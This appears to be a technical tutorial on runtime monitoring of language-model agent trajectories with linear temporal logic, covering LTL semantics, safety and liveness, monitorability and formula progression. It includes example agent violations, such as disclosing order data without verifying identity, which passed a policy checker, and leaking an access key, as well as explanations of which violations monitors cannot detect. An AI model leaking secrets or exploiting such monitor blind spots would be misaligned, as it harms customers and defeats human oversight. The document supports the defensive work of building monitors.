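# Runtime monitoring of safety and liveness properties over agent trajectories with linear temporal logic

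## What does it mean to check an agent's trajectory against a temporal formula?

Runtime monitoring, or runtime verification, checks a running system against a rule, using only the system's behaviour so far. The rule is often a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express statements about the order of events, such as that something never happens, that it eventually happens, or that it does not happen before something else. Researchers first developed the method for ordinary software and hardware. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied it to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools, for instance by searching a database, sending an email or deleting a file.

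An agent can break a rule without taking any single step that looks wrong. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A customer wants to return a digital camera, and the shop's policy requires the agent to first confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code. The agent instead fetched the order details and disclosed them without confirming who the customer was. DynaGuard, a language model that checks an agent's output against written policies, did not prevent this. Looking up an order and looking up a customer by email are both normal actions for a shop's agent, and it would have complied if it had looked up the customer by email before looking up the order. A filter that checks each call in isolation cannot take their sequence into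 account, so it must either allow the breach or block all order lookups.

Many of the rules that people want agents to follow have this form. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, point out that a money transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it, and that neither fact is visible in the call itself. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of a refund policy that caps the amount and also requires earlier approval. A filter that reads only the call can check the cap but not the approval.

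Checking only the final result can also miss a violation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code base. In one, the agent searches, opens a file and then answers. In the other, it gives the same answer without retrieving anything. If answers must rest on retrieved evidence, the second run breaks the rule, but a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell.

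A programmer can give a filter some memory. Kekatos and colleagues concede that some existing guardrail engines keep state, and that enough custom code can encode a check on a finite history. They object that developers must write such checks afresh for every application, in code that is hard to audit or reuse. Other methods could also catch the shop's agent, but temporal logic can replace a lot of special-purpose code with one short formula that has an exact meaning.

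### From steps to a trace

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, such as tool calls, messages and tool results. Whoever builds the monitor decides what counts as one step. Xiao and colleagues treat each agent action as one step and include the tool's result in the record of the call. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor whose clock, in its demonstration, ticks each time an agent is about to call a tool. The choice affects any rule that contains "next" or "within three steps", because those terms refer to steps in the trajectory rather than to seconds.

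A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step, such as "a file was deleted". A labelling function determines which propositions hold at a step, given the trajectory so far. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write it as L: (I × O)⁺ → 2^P, a map from non-empty sequences of input-output pairs to sets of propositions. Applying it at each step in turn yields the trace, which is the sequence of these sets. Whether the formula holds depends only on the trace, so two trajectories with the same trace get the same answer even if the agent's words differ.

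Suppose an agent handles customer requests for a company, and six propositions matter: req (a customer makes a request), ans (the request gets an answer), ok (someone approves), del (something is deleted), leak (a secret leaves the company) and done (the task is complete). Here are eight steps of an invented run.

| Step | Propositions that hold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {req} | A customer asks the company to erase an old file |
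| 2 | {} | The agent looks the file up |
| 3 | {ok} | A supervisor approves the deletion |
| 4 | {del, ans} | One tool call deletes the file and sends the customer a confirmation |
| 5 | {req} | The customer asks a further question |
| 6 | {} | The agent reads a web page |
| 7 | {leak} | The agent posts an access key to an outside address |
| 8 | {} | The agent reads another page |

An empty set means that none of the six propositions held at that step, though the agent may still have been acting. More than one proposition can hold at once, as two did at step 4.

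### The formulas and their meaning

The simplest LTL formulas are propositions and the constant true. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), X φ ("next φ") and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"). All other operators are shorthand for combinations of these. The formula φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ. The temporal operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") are defined below.

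A formula is true or false at a position of an infinite trace. Write σ for the trace and σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on for its sets, counting from 1. Then:

- a proposition p holds at position i if p is a member of σᵢ;
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both parts do;
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1;
- φ U ψ holds at i if there is some position j ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every position k with i ≤ k < j;
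- F φ holds at i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i;
- G φ holds at i if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.

The trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 1.

On the eight steps above, X ok holds at position 2 because ok is in σ₃. The formula ¬del U ok holds at position 1 because ok holds at j = 3 and there is no deletion at positions 1 and 2. The definition puts no condition on the left-hand formula at j itself, so the formula would still hold if step 3 had both approved and deleted. F, G and U all include the current position, so F ans holds at step 4, where the answer arrives.

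The last two clauses of the list, for F and G, add no expressive power. F p is the same as true U p, which holds at i if p holds at some position j ≥ i and true holds at every position from i up to but not including j. The second condition is always met, so only the first matters, and that is the clause for F p. Similarly, G p is the same as ¬F¬p. F¬p holds at i if p fails at some position from i onwards, so its negation holds if p holds at every position from i onwards, which is the clause for G p.

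### Two kinds of until

The until in the list above is strong: φ U ψ is false on any trace where ψ never comes. Weak until, with the symbol W, drops that demand. It is true if φ holds up to the moment when ψ comes, and also if ψ never comes and φ holds forever:

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

Manna and Pnueli use weak until in *Proving Precedence Properties*, where they call it "unless". Strong until can also be defined in terms of weak until, since φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ, where F ψ requires that ψ eventually hold.

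Everyday English obscures the difference between weak and strong until. Most people would say that an agent that only ever reads files, and never receives any approval, has obeyed the rule "no deletion before approval". The weak formula ¬del W ok is true of that agent, but the strong formula ¬del U ok is false because the approval never came. Even specialists gloss over this difference. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) uses the formula ¬p U init and explains it as the rule that nothing bad should happen before a program calls its init function. Strictly, that explanation fits the weak formula, since ¬p U init is also false if the program never calls init.

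Some tools express the same rule by looking backwards. The deletion rule of Kekatos and colleagues says that at every step, if there is a destructive action, there was an approval at that step or earlier. For plain propositions, this is equivalent to weak until. If the first deletion has an approval at or before it, then ¬del held until ok came. If there is no deletion, both versions are true. A team translating a written policy into LTL has to decide whether approval must happen regardless, as in a fixed workflow, or must come first only if there is a deletion.

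### Five properties of the example run

We use five formulas as rules for the run in the table. The fifth sets a deadline with F≤k p, which means that p holds now or within the next k steps. This is also shorthand. For example, F≤3 ans expands to ans ∨ X(ans ∨ X(ans ∨ X ans)).

| Formula | In everyday words |
|---|---|
| G ¬leak | The agent never sends a secret outside |
| F done | The agent completes its task sooner or later |
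| ¬del U ok | Approval comes at some point, and nothing is deleted before it |
| G(req → F ans) | Every request gets an answer, at once or later |
| G(req → F≤3 ans) | Every request gets an answer within three steps |

The last two differ only in the deadline, which matters a lot in practice. Without a deadline, the response can come after any delay. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice, which the company can satisfy by paying immediately or months later. Here, the request at step 1 is answered at step 4, the last step the deadline allows.

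These translations also allow more than they seem to. Once ok has occurred, ¬del U ok places no limit on what follows, so a single approval at step 3 would permit a hundred deletions of unrelated files. Similarly, one answer at step 9 would satisfy requests made at steps 5, 6 and 7, because the proposition ans does not record which request it answers. Where that matters, the rule needs variables. For this reason, Kekatos and colleagues use a first-order temporal logic, which can express the rule that an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object. Elkoussy and Perez also allow rules that range over all the files or entities in a trace. When there are only a few objects, a simpler remedy is to give each one its own propositions and its own copy of the formula.

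### An infinite trace and a finite record

We judge an agent by an infinite trace because temporal logic has to cover programs that are not supposed to stop. Philosophers and logicians had studied "tense logics" for some time when Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted one of them, with the operators F and G, to reasoning about computer programs. Earlier work on correctness had mostly dealt with programs that compute something and stop, for which one can specify the correct result. An operating system should instead keep running and responding. Pnueli expressed this responsiveness as G(p → F q), which means that whenever p is true, a state in which q is true will eventually follow. The fourth property in the table is an instance of this formula. *On the temporal analysis of fairness* later added the operator until, arguing that it was needed to analyze responsiveness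 and fairness.

Most agent runs end, so some researchers conclude that the logic should be about finite traces. Xiao and colleagues take this approach, and count a request still waiting when the session closes as a failure. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue for keeping infinite traces in runtime verification because the observer has only the beginning of a longer behaviour and should not treat it as complete. While the agent is still working, the two approaches are in much the same position, since nobody knows what further steps may come.

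Online monitoring examines one run as it grows, auditing examines the logs of past runs, and model checking examines every run that a formal model of the system permits. Alamdari and colleagues note that any monitor can serve as an auditor if it is given successively longer prefixes of a log. Model checking gives a much stronger result because it covers runs that have not happened yet, but it needs a formal model of the system, which is usually unavailable for an agent built on somebody else's language model. Monitoring needs no such model, as Leucker and Schallhart stress, and can treat the system as a black box. However, a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far.

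At step 8 of the example run, the monitor can settle some formulas but not others. The leak at step 7 makes G ¬leak false, and the approval at step 3 makes ¬del U ok true, whatever happens later. F done and G(req → F ans) still depend on later steps. If step 9 is {ans, done} and every later set is empty, F done is true of the whole trace, and so is G(req → F ans), because the request from step 5 has its answer. If every set from step 9 onwards is empty, both formulas are false. The monitor has the same eight sets at step 8 in either case, so it cannot determine which continuation will follow.

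## What can a finite trajectory settle?

After some finite traces, nothing that happens later can change whether a formula is true. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001), distinguish two kinds. A bad prefix for a property is a finite trace that no continuation can make satisfy the property. A good prefix is one that no continuation can make violate it. A property here is a set of infinite traces, and the property of a formula is the set of traces that satisfy it. Write Σ^ω for the set of all infinite traces, and uw for the finite trace u followed by the infinite trace w. Then:

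- u is a bad prefix for P if uw ∉ P for every w ∈ Σ^ω;
- u is a good prefix for P if uw ∈ P for every w ∈ Σ^ω.

Once a run has produced a bad prefix, every longer prefix of that run is also bad, and the same is true of good prefixes.

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built a three-valued semantics called LTL₃ on this distinction. It has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on finite traces. The verdict is "satisfied" after a good prefix, "violated" after a bad prefix, and "inconclusive" after any other. They argue that two values would mislead. Before any approval or deletion has occurred, a two-valued monitor would have to label ¬del U ok true or false, and the person using the monitor could not tell whether that label was final.

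Here are the verdicts for four of the example properties after each step, with a question mark for inconclusive.

| Step | Propositions that hold | G ¬leak | F done | ¬del U ok | G(req → F ans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {req} | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | {} | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | {ok} | ? | ? | satisfied | ? |
| 4 | {del, ans} | ? | ? | satisfied | ? |
| 5 | {req} | ? | ? | satisfied | ? |
| 6 | {} | ? | ? | satisfied | ? |
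| 7 | {leak} | violated | ? | satisfied | ? |
| 8 | {} | violated | ? | satisfied | ? |

The verdict on G(req → F ans) does not change at step 4, when the first request is answered, because a later request could still go unanswered. F done has an identical column, but it becomes permanently satisfied if the agent completes its task at step 9. Nothing that happens at step 9 or later can produce a conclusive verdict on G(req → F ans).

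The definitions quantify over every infinite sequence of sets, including sequences that this agent could never produce. Suppose the company had cut off the agent's access to outside addresses before step 1, making a leak impossible. G ¬leak would still be inconclusive, because the monitor has no information about the agent's tools beyond what the trace contains.

Another consequence is that the verdicts on a formula's parts do not always determine the verdict on the whole. Before the first step, F leak and F ¬leak are both inconclusive, yet F leak ∨ F ¬leak is already satisfied, since leak must be either true or false at the first step. F leak ∨ F done also joins two inconclusive parts, but it is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL₃ could not be defined inductively on the structure of formulas. Amjad and colleagues found such a definition by assigning each formula two sets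 of traces, those that establish it and those that refute it, and combining the sets instead of the verdicts.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness is older than runtime monitoring. Proofs about a single program usually had two parts: partial correctness, meaning that the program gives the right result if it stops, and termination, meaning that it stops. To prove things about programs made of several processes running at once, Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, generalised partial correctness to safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and termination to liveness properties, which state that something must happen. He took both words from Petri net theory, as he explains in a later note on the paper, although their formal meanings there differ from his.

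These descriptions are too loose to classify every formula. ¬del U ok, for instance, forbids one thing and demands another. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proposed a formal definition of liveness, and the standard definitions of both terms now follow their work:

- P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a bad prefix;
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some infinite continuation in P.

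P is a liveness property exactly when it has no bad prefixes. The set of all infinite traces is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property, because every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, so a safety property with no bad prefixes can't be violated.

G ¬leak is a safety property because any trace that violates it contains a leak, and the prefix ending at that leak is bad. F done is a liveness property because any finite trace can be extended with a done step to satisfy it. G(req → F ans) is also a liveness property, since a single later answer serves all the requests so far. ¬del U ok is neither. It is not a safety property because an infinite trace of empty sets violates it without having a bad prefix, and it is not a liveness property because {del} is a bad prefix.

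Safety in this technical sense does not depend on how much harm a violation does. "The agent never uses a semicolon" is a safety property, while "whenever somebody orders the agent to shut down, it eventually does" is a liveness property.

### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their proof, the safety property for a given property P is cl(P), the set of infinite traces that have no bad prefix for P. The liveness property, L, consists of every trace in P and every trace outside cl(P).

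- cl(P) is a safety property. A trace outside cl(P) has a prefix u that is bad for P. Every continuation of u has that same prefix, so no continuation of u is in cl(P), and u is a bad prefix for cl(P) as well.
- L is a liveness property. If a finite trace u is not bad for P, some continuation of u is in P and therefore in L. If u is bad for P, all its continuations are outside cl(P) and therefore in L.
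- The intersection of cl(P) and L is P. A trace in P has no bad prefix, so it is in both sets. Conversely, a trace in cl(P) can be in L only by being in P.

Amjad and colleagues call cl(P) the safety closure of P. It is the smallest safety property that contains P. They prove the theorem differently, using the complements of these sets, and have checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

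Alpern and Schneider described the two classes in terms of topology. The distance between two different traces is 2^−n, where n is the number of steps before they first differ, so traces that share a long prefix are close. Safety properties are the closed sets of this space. A trace outside such a set has a bad prefix that no trace in the set shares, so traces in the set cannot come arbitrarily close to it. Liveness properties are the dense sets. Any finite prefix has a continuation in such a set, so the set has members arbitrarily close to every trace.

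To apply the theorem to ¬del U ok, start with its bad prefixes. They are the finite traces with a deletion at some step and no approval at that step or earlier. The infinite traces that have no such prefix are exactly those that satisfy weak until, so the safety closure of ¬del U ok is ¬del W ok. For the liveness part, F ok is enough, and the split is the familiar definition of strong until in terms of weak until:

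¬del U ok = (¬del W ok) ∧ F ok.

The proof's L is slightly larger than F ok because it also contains the traces that have a deletion but no approval. The intersection is the same either way, since ¬del W ok already excludes those traces.

This split also determines which violations a monitor can detect. A finite trace is bad for P exactly when it is bad for P's safety closure, cl(P), so a monitor for P can detect only violations of cl(P). With ¬del U ok, it can catch an unapproved deletion. If the agent neither deletes anything nor gets approval, the formula is false of the infinite trace, but the monitor's verdict stays inconclusive forever. A team that writes strong until to make approval compulsory therefore detects no more violations than a team that writes weak until. Both formulas are satisfied when approval comes in time, so the choice between them changes what the rule means but not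 when the monitor delivers a verdict.

An algorithm can split a rule into its safety and liveness parts. According to Manolios and Trefler, Alpern and Schneider later showed how to split a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite traces, into one automaton for each part. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, so the method covers every rule written in LTL.

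### Properties that a prefix can confirm

Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, but some have good ones. A property is a guarantee property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. Kupferman and Vardi call these co-safety properties because their negations are safety properties. One example is F done, whose negation is G ¬done. Another is ¬del U ok, because any trace that satisfies it contains an approval, and the prefix ending at the first approval is good.

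Amjad and colleagues remark that guarantee could serve as an alternative to liveness in formalizing Lamport's idea that something good must happen. Of the example properties, F done is both a guarantee and a liveness property, ¬del U ok is only a guarantee property, and G(req → F ans) is only a liveness property.

The classes also help interpret an inconclusive verdict. For a safety property, it means the agent has not broken the rule so far, and if the verdict stays inconclusive forever, the rule holds. For a guarantee property, it means the agent has not yet met the requirement, and if the verdict stays inconclusive forever, the requirement is never met. Outside these classes, even an endless series of inconclusive verdicts may not settle whether the property holds. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. A trace in which only p holds at every step satisfies this formula,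 and one in which only q holds at every step violates it, but a monitor returns an inconclusive verdict at every step of both.

### Why no prefix settles the response property

G(req → F ans) has neither good nor bad prefixes. Let u be any finite trace at all.

- Follow u with {req} forever. The first of these new requests never gets an answer, so the formula is false, and u is not a good prefix.
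- Follow u with {ans} forever. Every request in u gets an answer, and there are no later requests, so the formula is true, and u is not a bad prefix.

The argument works for any u, including the empty trace and a log of a million steps. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will be useful for this property.

Formulas of this kind are common. Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for a published collection of temporal specifications, which Dwyer and others compiled from a survey of existing ones. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas, 43 (44 elsewhere in the same paper) yielded a monitor with only one state, whose verdict is always inconclusive. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites this result as 44% and proposes a different semantics that makes more formulas monitorable. The collection describes ordinary concurrent and reactive systems, so the proportion may be quite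 different among rules for language-model agents.

The conclusion about G(req → F ans) assumes, among other things, that both futures in the proof are possible. If, after step 8, the company disables the agent's only means of replying, the request from step 5 will never get an answer, and an engineer who knows this can call the rule broken. A monitor that has only the formula and the trace cannot, because a prefix is bad only if every continuation violates the formula, and the definition also counts continuations in which the agent answers. The engineer would have to supply the missing information as a partial model of the system.

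The proof also assumes that the run never ends. If a finite trace can count as complete, a request still unanswered at the last step is a violation, but the monitor can report it only after receiving a signal that the run has ended.

Amjad and colleagues have in mind monitors whose verdicts are irrevocable. A monitor with revocable verdicts could usefully report at step 8 that a request is waiting, then withdraw the report if an answer came. Adding a deadline avoids the problem by changing the property. The formula G(req → F≤3 ans) is a safety property because a missed deadline shows up in a finite trace.

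### How monitorable a property can be

Some properties receive a verdict on some traces but not on others. To describe these cases, Bauer and colleagues add a third kind of prefix to good and bad ones: a finite trace is ugly for a property if no finite extension of it is good or bad. The operator can switch the monitor off after an ugly prefix, since no verdict will ever come. Every finite trace is ugly for G(req → F ans).

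Not every prefix is good, bad or ugly. The trace {req}, {} is none of these for ¬del U ok, because a third step of {ok} would make it good and a third step of {del} would make it bad.

Amjad and colleagues order three definitions of monitorability so that each one's class of monitorable properties contains the next. The middle definition comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart and is named after their initials.

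| Class | Requirement | Member that fails the next requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one finite trace is good or bad | X ok ∨ G F ans |
| BLS | No finite trace is ugly | G ¬leak |
| Strong | Every infinite trace has a good or bad prefix | (last class) |

G(req → F ans) is not even weakly monitorable. The formula in the first row, adapted from an example by Amjad and colleagues, is true if approval comes at step 2 or answers come infinitely often. Any trace with an approval at step 2 has a good prefix of two steps, so the formula is weakly monitorable. In the example run, step 2 is empty, so the formula is true only if answers come infinitely often, which no finite trace can establish or refute. The prefix {req}, {} is therefore ugly, and the formula is not BLS monitorable.

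Such cases may be rare in practice. In the collection that Bauer and colleagues examined, no formula whose monitor could reach a verdict had an ugly prefix.

The property G ¬leak is in the BLS class but not in the strong class. A single leak would turn any leak-free prefix into a bad prefix, so a verdict is always possible, but the monitor never reaches one if the agent never leaks.

Strong monitorability requires a verdict on every run. Amjad and colleagues prove that the strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. Two examples are X ok, which step 2 decides, and F≤3 ans, which step 4 decides at the latest. Both examples rely on there always being another step. When runs may be finite or infinite, a monitor cannot count on a next step. Amjad and colleagues cite a result by Aceto and others that only the two trivial properties, satisfied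 by every trace or by none, are strongly monitorable in that setting.

All safety properties are BLS monitorable. Let P be a safety property and u a finite trace. If every continuation of u is in P, then u is good. Otherwise, some continuation is not in P and so has a bad prefix. If this prefix is no longer than u, then u is already bad. If it extends u, then u can still lead to a bad verdict. So u is never ugly. The same argument with good and bad exchanged covers guarantee properties. The class also contains properties of neither kind, such as ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. A step with r makes any undecided prefix good, and a step with none of the three propositions makes it bad. Bauer and colleagues use this formula to rebut the popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties.

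BLS monitorability is also preserved under negation and finite conjunction and disjunction, but weak monitorability is not always preserved under conjunction. For example, X ok ∨ G F ans and X ¬ok ∨ G F ans are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to G F ans, which has no good or bad prefixes.

A BLS monitorable rule can contain a requirement that the monitor never checks. Suppose a team combines two of its rules into the formula G ¬leak ∧ G(req → F ans). Any finite trace without a leak can be extended with a leak, which makes it bad, so the formula has no ugly prefixes and is BLS monitorable. But only prefixes that contain a leak are bad, so an agent that left every customer request unanswered and leaked nothing would never trigger a violated verdict. The team would notice this gap if it classified the two rules separately before combining them.

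## How does formula progression turn always, eventually and until into a monitor?

The definitions of good and bad prefixes refer to every infinite continuation of a finite trace, and no program can try them all. Formula progression computes verdicts without trying any. After each step, the monitor rewrites its formula into a residual formula, which expresses what the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the residual is false, no continuation can satisfy the original formula, and if it is true, every continuation will. The rewriting rules below follow *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000), which uses them in a program that searches for plans.

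### Splitting a formula into now and later

Progression rests on three equivalences, the expansion laws. Each splits a temporal formula into a condition on the current step and a condition on the trace from the next step onwards:

- G p = p ∧ X G p
- F p = p ∨ X F p
- p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))

The expansion laws for F and G follow from the operators' definitions. F p holds at position i if p holds at some position j ≥ i. Either j = i and p holds now, or j ≥ i + 1 and F p holds at the next position. G p holds at i if p holds at i and at every later position, which means that p holds at i and G p holds at i + 1.

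For until, suppose p U q holds at i, with q holding at position j. If j = i, then q holds now, and p does not have to hold at any position. If j > i, then p has to hold at i, and the same j makes p U q true at i + 1. Conversely, if p holds at i and p U q holds at i + 1, then p holds at every position from i until q holds, so p U q holds at i. The same reasoning works for any formulas in place of p and q, including temporal ones.

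Weak until has the same law as strong until, p W q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p W q)), so a monitor gives the same verdicts for ¬del U ok and ¬del W ok.

### The rewriting rules

Let s be the set of propositions that hold at the current step. The monitor can replace every condition on the current step with true or false. It can also remove the X in front of each condition on the future, because the rest of the trace begins at the next step. prg(φ, s) denotes the result of rewriting φ this way. The full definition follows, where α and β are any formulas.

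| Formula φ | prg(φ, s) |
|---|---|
| true | true |
| false | false |
| a proposition p | true if p is in s, otherwise false |
| ¬α | ¬prg(α, s) |
| α ∧ β | prg(α, s) ∧ prg(β, s) |
| α ∨ β | prg(α, s) ∨ prg(β, s) |
| X α | α |
| G α | prg(α, s) ∧ G α |
| F α | prg(α, s) ∨ F α |
| α U β | prg(β, s) ∨ (prg(α, s) ∧ (α U β)) |

prg is recursive, and it always terminates because each rule applies it only to formulas shorter than its input. The rules for G, F and U also keep the original formula unchanged in the result, which carries the requirement over to the next step. Implication needs no rule of its own because α → β is short for ¬α ∨ β, so it progresses to prg(α, s) → prg(β, s).

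Progression produces many true and false constants, and simplification removes most of them. The basic identities are that false ∧ α is false, true ∧ α is α, true ∨ α is true, false ∨ α is α, ¬true is false and ¬false is true. Bacchus and Kabanza simplify during progression, not only afterwards, which saves work because the program can skip the right half of a conjunction if the left half progresses to false.

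As an example, here is the progression of G(req → F ans) through a step at which only req holds:

```
prg(G(req → F ans), {req})
  = prg(req → F ans, {req}) ∧ G(req → F ans)
  = (true → (false ∨ F ans)) ∧ G(req → F ans)
  = F ans ∧ G(req → F ans)
```

The rest of the trace must contain an answer to this request, and the original rule still applies to any later requests.

Alamdari and colleagues give an example with one temporal operator inside another. The formula F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) is true if somebody picks an object up at some step and puts it down at a later one. After a step at which pickup holds, it progresses to

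F putdown ∨ F(pickup ∧ X F putdown).

This is equivalent to F putdown, because any trace that satisfies the right-hand side also contains a putdown. The basic identities cannot remove the right-hand side, since it contains no true or false. It is harmless here because the whole formula becomes true at the next putdown, but redundant subformulas like this can accumulate and make the residual grow.

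### The monitor

The monitor is a short loop around prg. It takes a formula φ and a labelling function L.

```
residual := simplify(φ)
for each new step of the trajectory:
    s := L(trajectory up to this step)
    residual := simplify(prg(residual, s))
    if residual = false:      report "violated"
    else if residual = true:  report "satisfied"
    else:                     report "inconclusive"
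```

A conclusive verdict is permanent, as LTL₃ requires, because true progresses to true and false progresses to false at every step. The program can therefore stop at the first conclusive verdict.

The monitor stores only the residual between steps. The loop never rereads earlier sets of the trace and doesn't need a step count. The labelling function may still need the earlier trajectory, for example to decide whether a message answers a customer's question.

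### The example run, step by step

The next table has the residuals of four example properties after each step of the run. R stands for G(req → F ans).

| Step | Propositions that hold | G ¬leak | F done | ¬del U ok | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {req} | G ¬leak | F done | ¬del U ok | F ans ∧ R |
| 2 | {} | G ¬leak | F done | ¬del U ok | F ans ∧ R |
| 3 | {ok} | G ¬leak | F done | true | F ans ∧ R |
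| 4 | {del, ans} | G ¬leak | F done | true | R |
| 5 | {req} | G ¬leak | F done | true | F ans ∧ R |
| 6 | {} | G ¬leak | F done | true | F ans ∧ R |
| 7 | {leak} | false | F done | true | F ans ∧ R |
| 8 | {} | false | F done | true | F ans ∧ R |

As long as there is no leak, G ¬leak progresses to true ∧ G ¬leak, which simplifies to G ¬leak. At step 7, ¬leak progresses to false, which makes the conjunction false. Because done never holds, F done progresses to false ∨ F done at every step, which simplifies to F done. A step with done would turn it into true ∨ F done, which simplifies to true.

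At steps 1 and 2, ¬del U ok progresses to false ∨ (true ∧ (¬del U ok)), which simplifies to the same formula. At step 3, the approval makes the left disjunct true, so the residual becomes true. The deletion at step 4 therefore has no effect.

R gains the conjunct F ans at step 1. At step 4 the answer turns F ans into true, leaving only R, as before the first step. The second request brings F ans back at step 5. Unlike the verdicts, this column shows when a request is waiting, because the residual then contains F ans. A monitor could use this to give the operator a revocable warning, but not to report how many requests are open or how old they are. A second request before the first answer only adds another copy of F ans, which a good simplifier merges with the existing one. The version with a deadline keeps count of the steps left, since F≤3 ans progresses to F≤2 ans if no answer comes.

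Now suppose that steps 3 and 4 had happened in the opposite order, so that the agent deleted the file first and the supervisor approved the deletion afterwards. The trace would begin {req}, {}, {del, ans}, {ok}, and at step 3 the monitor would compute:

```
prg(¬del U ok, {del, ans})
  = false ∨ (¬true ∧ (¬del U ok))
  = false
```

The approval at step 4 comes too late to change the verdict, since false progresses to false. This trace satisfies the liveness part of the rule, F ok, but violates the safety part, ¬del W ok.

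### Why the rewriting gives the right answer

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that a single progression step preserves the meaning of the formula. Write sw for the infinite trace that starts with the set s and continues with the infinite trace w. For every formula φ,

sw satisfies φ if and only if w satisfies prg(φ, s).

The proof, by induction on the structure of φ, shows that the theorem holds for a formula if it holds for the formula's parts.

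- A proposition p is true of sw exactly if p is in s. In that case prg(p, s) is true, which every w satisfies. Otherwise it is false, which no w satisfies.
- sw satisfies ¬α exactly if it does not satisfy α. By assumption, this is the case exactly if w does not satisfy prg(α, s), which means that w satisfies ¬prg(α, s). Conjunction and disjunction work in the same way.
- sw satisfies X α exactly if w satisfies α, by the definition of X.
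- By the expansion law, sw satisfies α U β exactly if sw satisfies β, or sw satisfies α and w satisfies α U β. By assumption, we can replace "sw satisfies β" with "w satisfies prg(β, s)", and do the same for α. The result is the progression rule for until.
- The cases of G and F follow from their own expansion laws.

In the until case, the induction assumes the theorem only for α and β, which are both shorter than α U β, and leaves the copy of α U β unchanged, so the argument is not circular.

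A second induction, on the number of steps, extends the theorem to finite traces. Let φ₀ be the original formula and let φₙ be prg(φₙ₋₁, σₙ), the residual after step n. The claim is that for every infinite trace w,

σ₁…σₙw satisfies φ₀ if and only if w satisfies φₙ.

For n = 0 there is nothing to prove. If the claim holds for n − 1 steps, applying it to the continuation σₙw shows that σ₁…σₙw satisfies φ₀ exactly if σₙw satisfies φₙ₋₁. By the one-step theorem, σₙw satisfies φₙ₋₁ exactly if w satisfies φₙ.

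The residual alone now determines whether a prefix is good or bad. The first n steps are a bad prefix for φ₀ exactly if φₙ is a contradiction, meaning that no trace satisfies it, and a good prefix exactly if φₙ is a tautology, meaning that every trace does. The theorem also justifies discarding the past, because if two prefixes lead to equivalent residuals, exactly the same continuations are acceptable after both. For R in the example, the same continuations are acceptable after step 4 as before step 1.

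### What the simplifier has to recognise

The loop above checks only whether the simplifier has reduced the residual to the constant false. A residual can be a contradiction even if the simplifier has not reduced it to false.

The monitor is sound, meaning that every conclusive verdict is correct, as long as the simplifier never changes a formula's meaning. If the residual simplifies to false, it is a contradiction, so the trace is a bad prefix. The monitor is complete, meaning that it reports every good and bad prefix as soon as it occurs, only if the simplifier turns every tautology into true and every contradiction into false.

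*Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) states that repeated progression yields exactly the verdicts of LTL₃: satisfied if the result is true, violated if it is false, and inconclusive otherwise. Amjad and colleagues point out that the inconclusive case depends on the simplifier. Their example, written in the propositions of the example run, is X ok ∨ X ¬ok. Every trace satisfies this formula, so the correct verdict before the first step is "satisfied". However, the basic identities do not simplify it, nor do they simplify ok ∨ ¬ok, which it becomes after one progression step.

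Amjad and colleagues proved a version of the claim that takes this into account, in which the final residual can be any formula that every trace satisfies, not just the symbol true. A finite trace is a good prefix if and only if progression through it leads to such a formula, and a bad prefix if and only if progression leads to a formula that no trace satisfies. Two lemmas prove the two directions of the equivalence for a single step, and induction on the length of the trace extends them to whole traces. The proof first appeared in a shorter paper by Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, together with a formalisation in Isabelle/HOL. The machine-checked result covers the progression rules but no particular simplifier, so anyone who builds a monitor still has to choose one and establish what it can recognise.

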